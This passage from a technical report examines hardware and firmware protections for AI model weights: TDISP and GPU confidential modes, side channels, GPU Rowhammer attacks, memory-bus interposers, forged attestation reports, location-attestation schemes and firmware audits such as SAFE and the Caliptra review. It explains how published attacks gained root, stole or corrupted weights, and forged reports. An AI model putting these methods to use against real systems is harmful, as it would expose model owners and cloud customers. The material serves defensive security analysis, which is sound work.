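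### Attaching a device with TDISP

Staging buffers slow every transfer by adding an extra copy and software encryption. The driver's developers must also decide what to protect on each path, and they can miss something, as the exposed headers on the H100 show. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP), part of the PCIe standard, instead lets a device join a trusted execution environment (TEE) and access that environment's private memory directly. A TEE is an isolated environment such as a confidential virtual machine.

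In outline, the process has four steps:

1. A trusted component on the processor side authenticates the device through SPDM. The two ends then set up keys for Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE), which encrypts traffic on the PCIe link in hardware.
2. The device locks its configuration, so the host can't change it after the check.
3. The virtual machine receives the device's identity, firmware measurements and configuration, and decides whether to accept it.
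4. If the virtual machine accepts, the processor lets the device read and write approved parts of its private memory. The device marks its trusted PCIe messages with a special bit, and the processor checks which memory each device may use.

If someone changes the locked configuration, the device enters an error state and has to go through the process again. According to Synopsys' *TEE Device Interface Secure Protocol (TDISP) for PCIe and CXL*, the standard also covers detaching a device securely, which matters when the next customer gets the same GPU.

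With staging buffers, a GPU with malicious firmware can misuse the data it receives but can't read the rest of the virtual machine's memory. With TDISP's direct access, it can also read or alter any private memory that the virtual machine has opened to it, so the customer has more reason to examine the firmware behind the measurements in step 3.

The processor, the GPU and their software all have to support TDISP, and any PCIe switch between them has to pass the encrypted traffic through. Intel's version for processors is TDX Connect, and AMD's is SEV-TIO. TDX Connect implements TDISP 1.0, according to *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025). The *TEE-IO Device Validation Utility* checks whether a device is compatible with TDX Connect, but a device could pass and still have a security flaw.

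NVIDIA lists TDISP as an option for Blackwell with compatible processors, firmware and drivers. But Gu and colleagues, citing NVIDIA's 590 driver release notes, report that both Hopper and Blackwell still relied on staging buffers. Linux 6.19, released in February 2026, added initial support for PCIe link encryption and device authentication. In May, Yin and Wang still described TDISP as missing from mainstream software.

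### AMD's accelerators and the cloud companies

The MI455X is the GPU in AMD's 72-GPU Helios rack. AMD compares it with NVIDIA's Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, so it is newer than the NVIDIA chips in the table below. AMD lists a root of trust in the silicon, SPDM, a trusted execution environment with Trusted I/O, and optional encryption between GPUs in its white paper on the chip's architecture. AMD also says a virtual machine needn't trust the host operating system, and that protection extends across GPUs when a virtual machine uses several.

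| Protection | NVIDIA H100 | NVIDIA Blackwell | AMD MI455X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor to GPU | Encrypted staging buffers | Encrypted staging buffers; TDISP with a compatible system | Trusted I/O |
| Between GPUs | None in Protected PCIe mode | Encrypted NVLink | Optional AES-256-GCM encryption |
| GPU memory | Firewall | Firewall; accounts of encryption conflict | Encryption claimed for the rack, without naming the memory |
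| GPUs per confidential virtual machine | One or eight | One, two, four or eight on the B300 | Several; no number given |
| Device attestation | Yes, through SPDM | Yes, through SPDM | Yes, through SPDM |

The table compares designs, and the evidence for them is uneven. Outsiders have tested the H100's firewall and data paths. AMD's entries come from its own product documents, which describe the features in a few sentences. For example, the MI455X connects to its host processor through AMD's Infinity Fabric instead of PCIe, and the white paper doesn't explain how Trusted I/O works over that link. The host processor also gets direct access to GPU memory, so a customer would need to know how the chip keeps the host out.

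AMD (2026) also advertises secure boot, a DICE identity, attestation, and use with SEV on its server processors for the MI350P, an accelerator on a PCIe card. AMD expected large deployments of Helios in the second half of 2026 and the related MI430X in 2027.

The confidential GPUs that Google and Microsoft rent out are made by NVIDIA. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites Google Cloud's documentation for H100s in its A3 machines, and *Confidential LLM Inference* lists a similar offer on Microsoft's Azure. A customer can't judge from these services how well Google's TPU or Microsoft's Maia would protect the same workload. The table omits both chips, along with Amazon's Trainium and Huawei's Ascend, but that isn't evidence that they lack these protections. A customer comparing these chips should ask what protections the accelerator itself has,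 because a confidential virtual machine on the CPU doesn't protect weights after they move to an unprotected chip.

### Shutdowns, the virtual machine and side channels

Confidential computing doesn't protect availability, so the operator can still disconnect the network, cut the power or refuse to start the virtual machine. The keys disappear when the GPU resets, so a shutdown shouldn't let the operator read the weights.

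The virtual machine is part of the *trusted computing base*, all the hardware and code that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. This base includes the machine's operating system, NVIDIA's driver and the serving software, because a bug in any of them could let an attacker reach the decrypted weights. To remove unnecessary access, NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template*, a checklist for such deployments, disables remote login over SSH and administrator command lines. It also requires someone to register the hash of the virtual machine's image before a production key is released.

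The CPU is also part of the trusted computing base. Gu and colleagues list several published attacks on both SEV-SNP and TDX, some of which needed firmware updates to fix. Even with a perfectly secure GPU, a customer could lose the weights to one of these attacks before they reach the GPU. Attacks on the memory bus can also bypass the protections.

*Side channels* reveal information indirectly, for example through timing or memory use. NVIDIA turns off the GPU's performance counters in full confidential mode because they could show what a program is doing. Asad and Grunseid found that it also restricts precise timers and profiling tools. A separate developer mode, CC-DevTools, keeps encryption on but turns the counters back on, so a customer should check which mode is active.

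Even with these restrictions, the operator can see when encrypted messages pass between the processor and the GPU, and on the H100 can read some of their headers. That might be enough to tell when a model is busy, or perhaps to estimate the length of its answers. Nobody has shown that the header and timing leaks on the H100 reveal a prompt or a model's weights, but a customer who wants to hide usage patterns as well as data can't rely on confidential computing alone.

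## Attacks that succeed after a clean boot

Secure boot and attestation check a machine at particular moments, but the machine may then run for months. An attacker who changes something after it is checked but before it is used, as in the Eclypsium demonstration, can leave every hash and signature valid.

Checking more often shortens this gap. If the server hashed the weights in memory every hour, a change at a random moment would go unnoticed for half an hour on average. But frequent checks don't help if the attacker can forge the results.

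Rowhammer attacks change memory after the boot check. An attacker who attaches a device to a server's memory bus can steal the key that signs attestation reports, so a customer can't rely on a new report either.

### Rowhammer on a GPU

DRAM, the usual kind of computer memory, stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells sit in tightly packed rows. Each time the chip opens a row, cells in neighbouring rows lose a little charge. The chip restores the charge at regular intervals, at least every 32 milliseconds in the GDDR6 memory of many graphics cards. A program that opens the same rows often enough before the charge is restored can flip bits in neighbouring rows. Ordinary access permissions don't stop this, because the program never directly accesses the data it changes.

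Rowhammer attacks flip bits in memory by repeatedly accessing neighboring rows. Researchers had studied them on ordinary processors for a decade before *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) produced the first flips in the memory of an NVIDIA GPU, the RTX A6000 workstation card. The attacker needed only permission to run ordinary programs on a GPU shared with the victim. The attack produced about two flips in each memory bank, a section of a memory chip, and one of them cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%.

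One bit can do so much damage because of how computers store fractions. In a common 16-bit format, five of the bits hold an exponent, which sets the number's scale. Flipping the highest exponent bit of a weight of 0.5 turns it into 32,768. The model multiplies its inputs by that number, and the result swamps the other weights' contributions.

### From wrong answers to control of the server

Three attacks published in 2026 target the GPU's *page tables*, which translate a program's addresses into physical locations and so determine which memory the program can reach. Flipping a bit in the right entry can give the attacker's program access to the page tables themselves. The program can then read and write all of the GPU's memory, including other users' data.

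To take over the whole server, the attacker also has to reach the main processor's memory. An *IOMMU*, a hardware unit, can restrict which parts of that memory a device may access. Two of the attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, worked only with the IOMMU off. *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier, 2026) describes this as the default setting. GeForge gave the attacker a root shell, a command line with full administrator rights, on a machine with an RTX 3060 card.

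The third attack, GPUBreach, obtained a root shell with the IOMMU enabled by exploiting memory-safety flaws in NVIDIA's driver, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *GPU Rowhammer Attack Enables Privilege Escalation and Full System Compromise*. Its developers also showed they could extract a language model's weights from GPU memory. CyberInsider's *New GPUBreach attack achieves root access via memory corruption* reports that they reduced a model's accuracy by altering instructions in cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix arithmetic. This alteration leaves the weights unchanged, so hashing them again would not detect it.

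Error correction in the GPU's memory stopped all these attacks, and NVIDIA recommended it as the main defence. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) then produced enough bit flips to get past it.

| Attack | Flips per gigabyte on an RTX A6000, error correction off | Protections that had to be off | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Error correction | Ruined a model's accuracy |
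| GeForge | 18 | Error correction and IOMMU | Root on the server |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Error correction | Root on the server and stolen weights |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | Error correction and IOMMU | Access to all of the server's memory |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | None in one case, IOMMU in the others | Root on the server |

GPUThor concentrates its accesses on the rows next to its target, whereas earlier attacks used many of theirs on decoy rows to divert the memory's built-in defence. With error correction off, it produced between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four workstation cards. The best attacks on ordinary processors reach about 550,000 per gigabyte.

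Lin and colleagues' headline figure of 23,500 times more bit flips than GPUHammer compares GPUThor on an RTX A5000 with GPUHammer on an A6000. When they ran both attacks on the same cards, GPUThor produced between 143 and 2,602 times as many. Even so, with error correction off, GPUThor's method took over a server with an A6000 in 1.1 minutes, compared with 21.9 hours for GPUHammer's.

### GPUThor with error correction on

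Error correction stores extra bits with the data, so only some combinations of bits are valid. As a toy example, suppose the only valid blocks are 0000 and 1111, and the memory holds 0000. After an error, the circuit looks for the nearest valid block.

| Flipped bits | Block in memory | Response |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0001 | Restores 0000 |
| Two | 0011 | Reports an error, because both valid blocks are equally near |
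| Three | 0111 | Changes the block to 1111 and reports a successful repair |

The real code on these cards appears to use one extra byte for every 16 bytes of data, but it has the same limits. It corrects one bit flip and detects two, but three flips can look the same as one.

Press accounts differ on which cards GPUThor compromised with error correction on. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) reports root access on all four. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) names only the A6000, and the research paper supports that version. Lin and colleagues owned the A6000 but rented the other three cards from a cloud provider that didn't let them turn error correction on. The Next Web also says that 387 double flips and two triple flips occurred with error correction on, but the researchers counted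 those with it off. Both triple flips were on the A5000.

With error correction on, the A6000 had 94 double-bit errors that the card detected and one triple-bit error that it wrongly repaired. Twenty-six of the double-bit errors and the triple-bit error were in places useful for an attack. After the card detects a double-bit error, programs on the GPU keep running for about 10 milliseconds. Lin and colleagues used that time to get root on the server, but only with the IOMMU off. When the IOMMU was also on, only the triple-bit error led to root. The preparation took about four days and the final stage under two minutes.

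With both recommended protections on, the takeover depended on a single error on a single card. This shows that the combination isn't safe, but gives little indication of how often an attacker would succeed.

NVIDIA's August 2026 notice fits these results fairly well. According to a summary by OSG (2026), a research-computing consortium, NVIDIA advises owners to combine error correction with the IOMMU rather than rely on error correction alone, to monitor memory errors, and to review how they share GPUs. NVIDIA says a properly configured IOMMU can "block or substantially limit" the route to root, but the triple-bit case supports only "limit". A driver update alone doesn't solve the problem, because the weakness is in the memory chips.

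Crashing the card is much easier than taking over the server. Lin and colleagues caused about one uncorrectable error an hour on the A6000, and each one forced a reset. They estimate that these resets would make a cloud server unavailable for about 5.5 hours a day. Within 18 hours, the card had run out of spare memory rows in one bank and its replacement flag was set. A dishonest owner could cause these errors deliberately to claim a new card under warranty.

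A sudden rise in corrected errors can reveal an attack in progress, but the card's counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, and a wrongly repaired triple bit flip looks like an ordinary correction. Lin and colleagues recommend stronger error correction and memory that counts how often a program opens each row. Both need new hardware.

### Memory types and data-centre chips

All the cards that showed bit flips use GDDR6 memory and belong to NVIDIA's Ampere generation, which came out before the H100. The largest data-centre GPUs use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits beside the processor inside the chip package.

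| Memory | Flips found | No flips found |
|---|---|---|
| GDDR6 | RTX 3060, A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | RTX 3080 Mobile, A10, L4, L40, Ada-generation workstation cards |
| GDDR6X | None | RTX 4090 |
| HBM | None | A30, A100 |

The researchers tried GPUThor on one gigabyte of memory in each of four data-centre chips, the A10, L4, L40 and A30, but they tested a fifth, the A100, only with the weaker GPUHammer. CyberInsider (2026) reports that NVIDIA, too, cites the absence of bit flips on the GDDR6X and HBM2e devices tested. A different attack pattern might still work, because these chips may have different defences against Rowhammer.

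The Next Web raises the possibility that GPUThor could take over servers with an A100. Lin and colleagues argue that a triple-bit error would get past the A100's error correction, but they haven't produced a bit flip on an A100 or tested the H100 or Blackwell's data-centre GPUs. Newer HBM3 and GDDR7 chips have built-in error correction, but similar protection in ordinary DDR5 memory has already failed against Rowhammer.

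In the confidential modes of the H100 and Blackwell, each GPU belongs to one virtual machine at a time, so another tenant couldn't run a Rowhammer program on it. The attack would have to come from inside the customer's own virtual machine, for example from a malicious software package.

### Hashing the model on the GPU

A server could detect an altered weight by hashing the model again while it runs. This is slow on the main processor. Spoczynski and Melara, of Intel Labs, say a 100-gigabyte model takes several minutes, and the weights have to cross the link between the processor and the GPU. They propose running the hash on the GPU, where the weights already are.

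Their system splits the model into pieces, hashes each piece, and combines the hashes in pairs until one remains. This structure, a *Merkle tree*, saves work when the defender knows which piece changed. If a company fine-tunes one of 1,024 pieces, it only has to rehash that piece and recompute ten combined hashes. The tree saves much less work against Rowhammer, because the defender doesn't know which piece the attacker changed and has to rehash all of them.

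Spoczynski and Melara give a hashing latency of under a millisecond per gigabyte. They cite a GPU memory speed of one terabyte per second, but just reading a gigabyte at that speed takes a millisecond, so their latency figure requires faster memory and a hash program that keeps up with it. If the figure holds, checking a 100-gigabyte model would take less than a tenth of a second, and a check every minute would use under 0.2% of the GPU's time. PAL\*M took about 27 seconds to hash a 15-gigabyte model.

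The larger problem is that the GPU has to be trusted to check itself. An attacker who can write to all of its memory, as in GPUBreach, could alter the hash program or its result. Spoczynski and Melara list tamper-proof verification as a future feature that depends on Intel's TDX Connect. TDX Connect would tie the GPU to a protected virtual machine, but it wouldn't stop Rowhammer bit flips in the GPU's memory. A hash of the weights also doesn't detect changes to page tables or to the programs that use the weights.

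### WarpGuard and control-flow attestation

An attacker can also misuse approved GPU code without changing it. When one part of a program calls another, the GPU stores a *return address*, which tells it where to continue afterwards. If a bug lets overlong input overwrite that address, the attacker can send the GPU to a different part of the program. A hash of the code still matches because the instructions have not changed.

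*Control-flow attestation* records the path a program takes and compares it with a map of permitted paths. *WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to programs that run partly on a CPU and partly on a GPU. Recording every GPU thread would produce far too much data. NVIDIA GPUs run threads in groups of 32, called warps, that normally execute the same instruction together, so WarpGuard keeps one record per warp.

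WarpGuard also checks how the processor starts each GPU program. In one example, a robot has several approved vision models, and an attacker swaps the obstacle detector for another model that usually reports a clear path. Both models have valid hashes and follow permitted execution paths. WarpGuard can detect the swap because it has a list of which GPU programs are allowed at each point in the main program, and with how many threads.

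Lindenmeier and colleagues, most of whom work at NVIDIA, built WarpGuard for the Jetson Orin Nano, a small board for robots and other embedded devices. WarpGuard detected a published attack that hijacks a GPU program through its return address. They describe its overhead as moderate on standard benchmarks and eight AI workloads. These results may not carry over to a data-centre GPU running a large language model.

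WarpGuard wouldn't detect a bit flip in a model's weights, because the flip changes the program's numbers but not its execution path. Its design also assumes that the operating system, the GPU driver and NVIDIA's CUDA software are trustworthy. That makes sense for a robot whose owner controls all three, but it rules out protection against a dishonest cloud operator. An attack like GPUBreach, which takes over the operating system through the driver, could disable WarpGuard.

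### TEE.fail and Battering RAM

In 2025, researchers disclosed two attacks that place an interposer between a server's memory modules and their slots. TEE.fail records the encrypted data passing between the processor and its memory. Battering RAM maps several memory addresses to the same physical location, which lets the attacker reach protected data.

*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) traces both attacks largely to *deterministic* memory encryption. Server processors mix the memory address into the encryption, so the same value encrypts differently at different addresses. But at any one address, it always encrypts to the same result until the key changes.

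Suppose a program writes the bits of a secret key, one after another, to the same address, where encryption turns 0 into 83 and 1 into 27. An observer who records 83, 27, 27, 83 knows that the first and last bits match and that the middle two are their opposite, so the key is either 0110 or 1001. Working out any one bit reveals which. Mixing in a value that changes with every write would hide the pattern. Intel's SGX protection for consumer processors did this, but Intel discontinued it, partly because of its effect on performance. Changing the encryption on current server processors would require new hardware.

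*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of this kind of attack at under $1,000. Intel and AMD exclude it from their security guarantees, which cover passive physical attacks, such as reading the contents of a memory module after removing it, but not tampering with the memory bus of a running machine.

That exclusion is reasonable for a company that keeps its own servers in a guarded building, but it is a serious limitation for a remote customer, because the customer can't tell from an attestation report where the machine is or who can open it.

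### Forged processor reports and genuine GPUs

These attacks target the processor's memory. A GPU with HBM has no memory slots, so the same device wouldn't fit between the GPU and its memory. But a customer who rents an H100 still relies on the processor's report to know that the virtual machine is protected.

Intel's SGX and TDX keep the key that signs these reports in main memory, where an interposer can help an attacker extract it. The attacker can then start an ordinary virtual machine, whose contents they can read, and use the key to sign a report that describes it as protected. They can also attach a real H100, which has its own valid report. An AI lab that checks both reports would release the decryption key for its weights, and the attacker could read the weights in the virtual machine before they reach the GPU.

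On AMD's Milan processors, an operator can forge the processor's report using software alone. In either case, the GPU's firmware and isolation can work as designed and still fail to protect the model.

### TEE Anchor

Since current processors can't resist an interposer, Sakurai proposes checking who manages the machine. In TEE Anchor, an organisation with guarded data centres reads the processor's unique identifier from each of its machines and issues a signed certificate for it. During attestation, the customer's software compares the identifier in the processor's evidence with the one in the certificate.

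An attacker might buy a server, extract its signing key at home and use a forged report to pass the server off as part of a trusted company's data centre. The report would pass the processor maker's checks, but the maker's certificate ties the stolen key to the attacker's processor, so a check against the company's list of processors would fail. A company that sells a server or suspects an attack on one can revoke that server's certificate without waiting for the processor's maker.

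In Sakurai's tests, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds with Intel's TDX and SGX. Registering a machine took 5.7 to 7.1 milliseconds. TEE Anchor also supports AMD's SEV-SNP and Arm's equivalent, though Sakurai tested the Arm version in emulation because no production hardware was available. Intel has a similar scheme for its own processors, and AMD offers cloud providers signing keys that link a report to the provider.

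The certificate shows that a machine belongs to an organisation, but not that it is still in the right building. A stolen server would pass until the organisation revoked its certificate. A machine whose key an attacker extracted before delivery would also pass, unless the organisation reset its identity on arrival. TEE Anchor covers only the processor, so the customer still needs a separate way to tie the GPU to it. Most importantly, TEE Anchor assumes that nobody inside the organisation will attach an interposer.

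### Proof of Cloud

Rezabek and colleagues link a workload to a cloud provider by combining the processor's attestation report with a signed record of start-up measurements from a TPM. The cloud provider certifies the TPM, which can be physical or virtual. Some measurements appear in both records, so the customer's software can check that they agree. This makes it harder for an attacker to combine a valid report from their own machine with TPM evidence from a real data centre.

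The team built a version on Google Cloud servers with Intel's TDX and proved mathematically, under stated assumptions, that malicious software on the host can't fake the location. Sakurai cites the team's timings of about 550 milliseconds for a signed record from a physical TPM and 300 for a virtual one. That is roughly a hundred times as long as TEE Anchor's check takes, but short compared with loading a large model. The design doesn't yet work with AMD's SEV-SNP, which lacks the registers needed to record software that loads after a virtual machine starts.

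Proof of Cloud also depends on the provider's honesty. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a cloud company would lose more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain by attacking its own servers. This argument is plausible when a large company serves an ordinary customer, but weaker when an employee can sell stolen weights or the provider is acting under government orders.

In a separate project, the Proof of Cloud Alliance, several independent organisations maintain a public register of processor identifiers and locations. Members may visit a data centre to see a machine in person or fit it with a tamper-evident radio tag, and adding a machine to the register takes a majority vote. This reduces the trust a customer must place in one provider, but Sakurai points out that the process is expensive, and a large data centre would have to repeat it for thousands of servers.

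## What "open" and "auditable" mean for firmware and chips

A customer can use a register of trusted machines to check who runs a server, but not whether its firmware is sound. Someone other than the vendor has to examine the firmware to determine that, and vendors that call a product "open" may offer quite different kinds of access for this.

*Open* means published for anyone to read, so the term is of little use until the vendor specifies what it has published. *Auditable* means someone other than the vendor can check a security claim against the product in use. A product can be open without being auditable, for example if nobody can match the published source code to the firmware in the chip. A closed product can be partly auditable if an independent lab reads the unpublished code and publishes a hash of the version it read.

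### Six kinds of openness

| What is available | What an outsider can check | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Whether the design makes sense on paper, and whether the product's messages follow it | What happens inside the product |
| Source code | Whether that code has bugs or a back door | Whether the chip runs that code |
| Chip design | Whether the circuits, as designed, behave correctly | Whether the factory made those circuits |
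| Reproducible build | Whether the shipped firmware came from the published source | Whether the source is safe |
| Independent review | What a qualified lab examined and which problems it reported | What the lab missed or kept confidential |
| Public log of releases | Whether a device runs firmware that the vendor has disclosed to everyone | Whether that firmware is safe |

A published chip design usually consists of *register-transfer level* (RTL) code, which describes how data moves between a chip's storage elements at each clock tick. Engineers can simulate this code on an ordinary computer before anyone makes the chip. Caspia Technologies (2026), a company that sells software for finding flaws in chip designs, puts Caliptra's RTL at over 300,000 lines in more than 700 files. According to Microsoft, the project also publishes its tests and coverage reports, so outsiders can look for parts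 of the design that the tests miss.

### Matching source code to a signed file

A compiler turns source code into the binary file that a chip runs. Two people who compile the same source often get different files, because their compiler versions differ or the compiler inserts the time and date. A build is *reproducible* if anyone who follows the published instructions gets exactly the same file.

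Intel's *TDX Module* provides the source code and build instructions for the TDX module, the software that manages confidential virtual machines on Intel's processors. People outside Intel can use them to build a binary identical to the official one except for the signature, which only Intel can produce. A customer can then connect the source code to the binary, the binary to its hash, and the hash to the measurement in an attestation report.

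Reproducible builds take continuing work. A customer asked on Google Cloud Community whether Google published the source of its virtual machines' start-up firmware in a form others could reproduce byte for byte. The accepted answer was "not currently", with the explanation that any update to the compiler or to the outside code the firmware is based on can make the results differ again. The hosting company VPSBG publishes instructions for rebuilding its start-up firmware, but warns that settings such as the number of virtual processors also change the final measurement, so a customer has to reproduce those too.

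AMD's security firmware for its fourth-generation EPYC processors is a harder case. AMD has published source code that it says corresponds to version 1.55.25. In the licence, AMD makes the code available "to assess" and says it isn't accepting contributions. A commenter on Hacker News wrote that the code doesn't build and that some of it is missing. This is weak evidence, but if the commenter is right, nobody outside AMD can confirm that the signed firmware came from this source. The code would still help find bugs, since a bug in the source is probably in the product too. It would be much less useful for ruling out a back door, which AMD could have added to the binary alone.

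### A public log of firmware releases

A vendor can sign one version of its firmware for the public and another for a single customer, and both signatures will be valid. A public log makes this hard to do secretly. The vendor adds the hash of every release to an append-only list, usually stored as a Merkle tree. The log's operator signs the root hash, and the customer's verifier accepts firmware only with proof that its hash is in the tree. In a log of 1,024 releases, the proof is ten hashes.

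Suppose a vendor signs release 2.1 and also makes an altered copy for one customer. If the vendor logs the copy, anyone watching the log will notice two hashes for the same release, and if not, the customer's verifier will reject the copy. The log's operator could still show that customer a separate version of the log, so a careful design has independent witnesses compare and cosign the log's top hashes.

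Apple uses a log like this for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too large for its phones. A phone sends a request only to a server that attests that it is running software listed in the log. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* lists supported video BIOS and driver versions for its GPUs, with the status of their reference values. It helps customers choose a version, but NVIDIA can edit the web page, so it doesn't give the protection of a tamper-evident log.

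### Matching a design to the silicon

Even a complete published design doesn't show what the factory made. The Baochip-1x, a small security chip built by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, is a useful test case because its designers have tried to make both the design and the silicon open to inspection.

Andrew "bunnie" Huang, who helped design the Baochip-1x chip, calls it "mostly open" in bunnie studios' *Baochip-1x*. Outsiders can read and simulate the RTL for every part that computes on data. The closed parts include the internal bus, the USB interface's physical circuits and analogue components such as voltage regulators. Huang compares them to wires because data should come out of them unchanged. An outsider can test this for many inputs but can't rule out a back door that responds to an untested one.

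Even where the design is open, someone could add a few kilobytes of memory to the chip without changing its size or noticeably changing its power use. The extra memory could stay switched off until it received a secret sequence of commands, so a program that scanned every address wouldn't find it. It could then hold malicious code while the start-up check hashed all the memory listed in the design.

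Silicon is partly transparent to infrared light, so a suitable camera can photograph the circuits without damaging the chip. bunnie studios' *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (2026) describes how to compare such images with the Baochip's source code. The images show each block of memory and the circuits along its edge, but not individual bits. For example, the source describes one block as 1,024 rows of 32 bits, and the image shows 32 of these edge circuits, 16 on each side. The number of blocks also matches the source, and an extra block would be easy to see.

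An attacker who can customise memory at the factory might add an extra row. Huang thinks infrared imaging would probably reveal this on a chip of the Baochip's generation but can't guarantee it. The undetected memory would hold a few dozen bytes at most, enough for a copy of an encryption key. An electron microscope could settle the question but would destroy the chip, so a buyer could use it on samples but not on the chips going into service.

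Data-centre accelerators would be much harder to inspect than the Baochip. The Baochip's package is designed for infrared imaging, and its features are far larger than an H100's. NVIDIA hasn't published the H100's full design, so an inspector would have nothing to compare the image with. Comparing several H100s might expose a counterfeit, but it would miss a back door present in all of them.

### Reviews under the Open Compute Project's SAFE programme

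A vendor that won't publish its source code can show it to a reviewer under a confidentiality agreement. Data-centre companies have long commissioned such reviews, but Dark Reading's *OCP Launches SAFE to Standardize Firmware Audits* notes that only some customers saw the results. In 2023 Microsoft, Google and the Open Compute Project launched the Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement programme, or SAFE, so that vendors could commission one review and share its outcome with everyone.

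The vendor hires a lab that the project has approved. The Open Compute Project named Atredis, IOActive and NCC Group as the first three. Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson (2025), in *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to*, describe the process from the reviewer's side. The lab and the vendor begin with a threat model, which sets out the attacks that the product should withstand. The review can then have up to three scopes, each building on the previous one:

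- *Scope 1* looks for flaws that could compromise a component.
- *Scope 2* examines how components interact and where one trusts another.
- *Scope 3* covers physical attacks, such as disturbing a chip's power supply to make it skip a signature check.

A SAFE review gives the vendor a detailed report rather than a pass or fail result. The vendor fixes what it chooses to and can ask for a retest. IOActive's *OCP S.A.F.E. Cybersecurity Services* (2026) describes a confidential final report for the vendor and a digitally signed short report for publication. The lab publishes nothing unless the vendor requests it, but the vendor must publish the short report to claim SAFE endorsement. The lab can refuse to issue the short report if the vendor withheld too much information.

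The short report can make a closed product partly auditable because it ties the reviewer's findings to a particular firmware version, and a customer can use attestation to check whether a device runs that version. Keysight's *OCP S.A.F.E. Security Evaluation*, from another approved lab, describes a shift from hashes of firmware files to measurements taken on the running device, which should make this check easier. The customer still can't repeat the lab's work or read the full findings.

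The vendor also chooses and pays the reviewer and can keep an embarrassing report private, so the published reports probably give too favourable a picture of the reviewed products. The Open Compute Project acknowledges that conflicts of interest reduce the reports' value, and it checks labs against published requirements before approving them.

SAFE covers GPUs and other accelerators, as well as processors, drives and network devices. *OCP-SAFE, a systematic hardware security appraisal framework* (Bryankel, 2023) names AMD as one of the first companies to prototype a public short report, for its MI300X accelerator. Each report applies to one product and firmware version, so a buyer needs to look for that exact pair in the project's public repository.

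SAFE also doesn't specify which protections a device must have. The Open Compute Project added a separate list of requirements, S.O.L.I.D., in January 2026. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*, a SAFE reviewer can now check a device against that list as well as look for flaws.

### NCC Group's review of Caliptra

Caliptra went through SAFE before its first full release, and anyone can read the detailed report. Microsoft commissioned the security firm NCC Group, whose two consultants spent 30 person-days in August and September 2023 on the read-only boot code, the first replaceable firmware and the runtime firmware. They worked from a version dated 31 August 2023, about six months before version 1.0. Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler and colleagues (2023), in *Caliptra Security Assessment*, list 26 findings:

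| Severity | Findings |
|---|---|
| Critical | 0 |
| High | 2 |
| Medium | 5 |
| Low | 6 |
| Informational | 13 |

One of the high-severity flaws could have let an attacker run unsigned firmware. Caliptra's boot code shared a hashing circuit with other parts of the chip. A lock was supposed to limit the circuit to one user at a time, but the boot code didn't acquire the lock and confirm that it held it in a single step. Malicious code elsewhere on the chip could exploit the gap to make Caliptra verify a clean firmware image while loading a tampered one. The other high-severity flaw was in the records Caliptra keeps for different parts of the chip. A change to one part's record could affect the measurements used for another.

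By 13 October the Caliptra team had fixed 25 of the findings and accepted the risk of the remaining one, which was informational. While checking the fixes, the reviewers discovered one of the medium-severity flaws, which was hard to notice in the source code. The boot code read an important value twice, so that an attacker who disturbed the chip's power would have to corrupt both reads. The source seemed to put a random delay between them, but the compiled code had none, so an attacker who corrupted the first read could time the attack on the second exactly.

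The review was limited, even though all the code was open. Caliptra is written in Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors except in sections marked "unsafe". The code had hundreds of those sections, too many to check in the time available. The reviewers also had to use an outdated specification for one component, because the current draft was available only to members of the Trusted Computing Group.

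Caliptra has changed a great deal since then. Version 2.0 came with a second processor, and CHIPS Alliance (2025) planned a SAFE review of that processor's software. IOActive mentions ongoing work on Caliptra but gives no results. Keysight's *Caliptra Audits for OCP S.A.F.E. and CRA Readiness* says manufacturers must pass a trademark audit before they can say a product uses Caliptra. The audit gives buyers some assurance that a chip labeled as using Caliptra contains the published design.

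### What closed firmware costs reviewers

An open root of trust inside a closed GPU would let outsiders examine how the chip makes its keys, but not the firmware that manages the GPU's memory. It might not let them examine the start of the chain of trust either. Kisliakov and colleagues concluded that, in the version they reviewed, the chain of measurements began in the part of the chip that loaded Caliptra's firmware, and the vendor could keep that part's code secret.

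Gu and colleagues name three obstacles that they met in studying the H100: missing specifications, closed components and complexity.

NVIDIA's public documents show the H100's three security controllers in diagrams but don't define most of their functions. Gu and colleagues turned to NVIDIA's patents, which contain more detail. But companies write patents broadly to cover many products, so a patent may describe something the H100 doesn't do.

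The firmware on those controllers is closed, so the researchers had to infer its behaviour from outside. They could often say only that the "evidence indicates" a controller does a particular job. Kisliakov and colleagues had the source code, so they could identify the faulty lines and test the repairs.

The system would still be complex if NVIDIA published the firmware. NVIDIA wanted existing programs to work without changes, so it added protection to several older ways of moving data, each with its own format, and a reviewer has to study all of them. Published source code would make this easier but would also give the reviewer much more to read.

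Even a cooperative vendor may not give reviewers full access. When Google reviewed Intel's TDX with Intel's help, it had no access to the processor's microcode or low-level hardware documents. Google (2023) acknowledged that some aspects of the review were therefore "based on trust". Intel published the source of the components Google had reviewed, but not the microcode.

### Who finds the flaws

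The case for openness is that outsiders will find flaws in a published design, the vendor will fix them, customers will run the corrected version, and publication will help defenders more than attackers.

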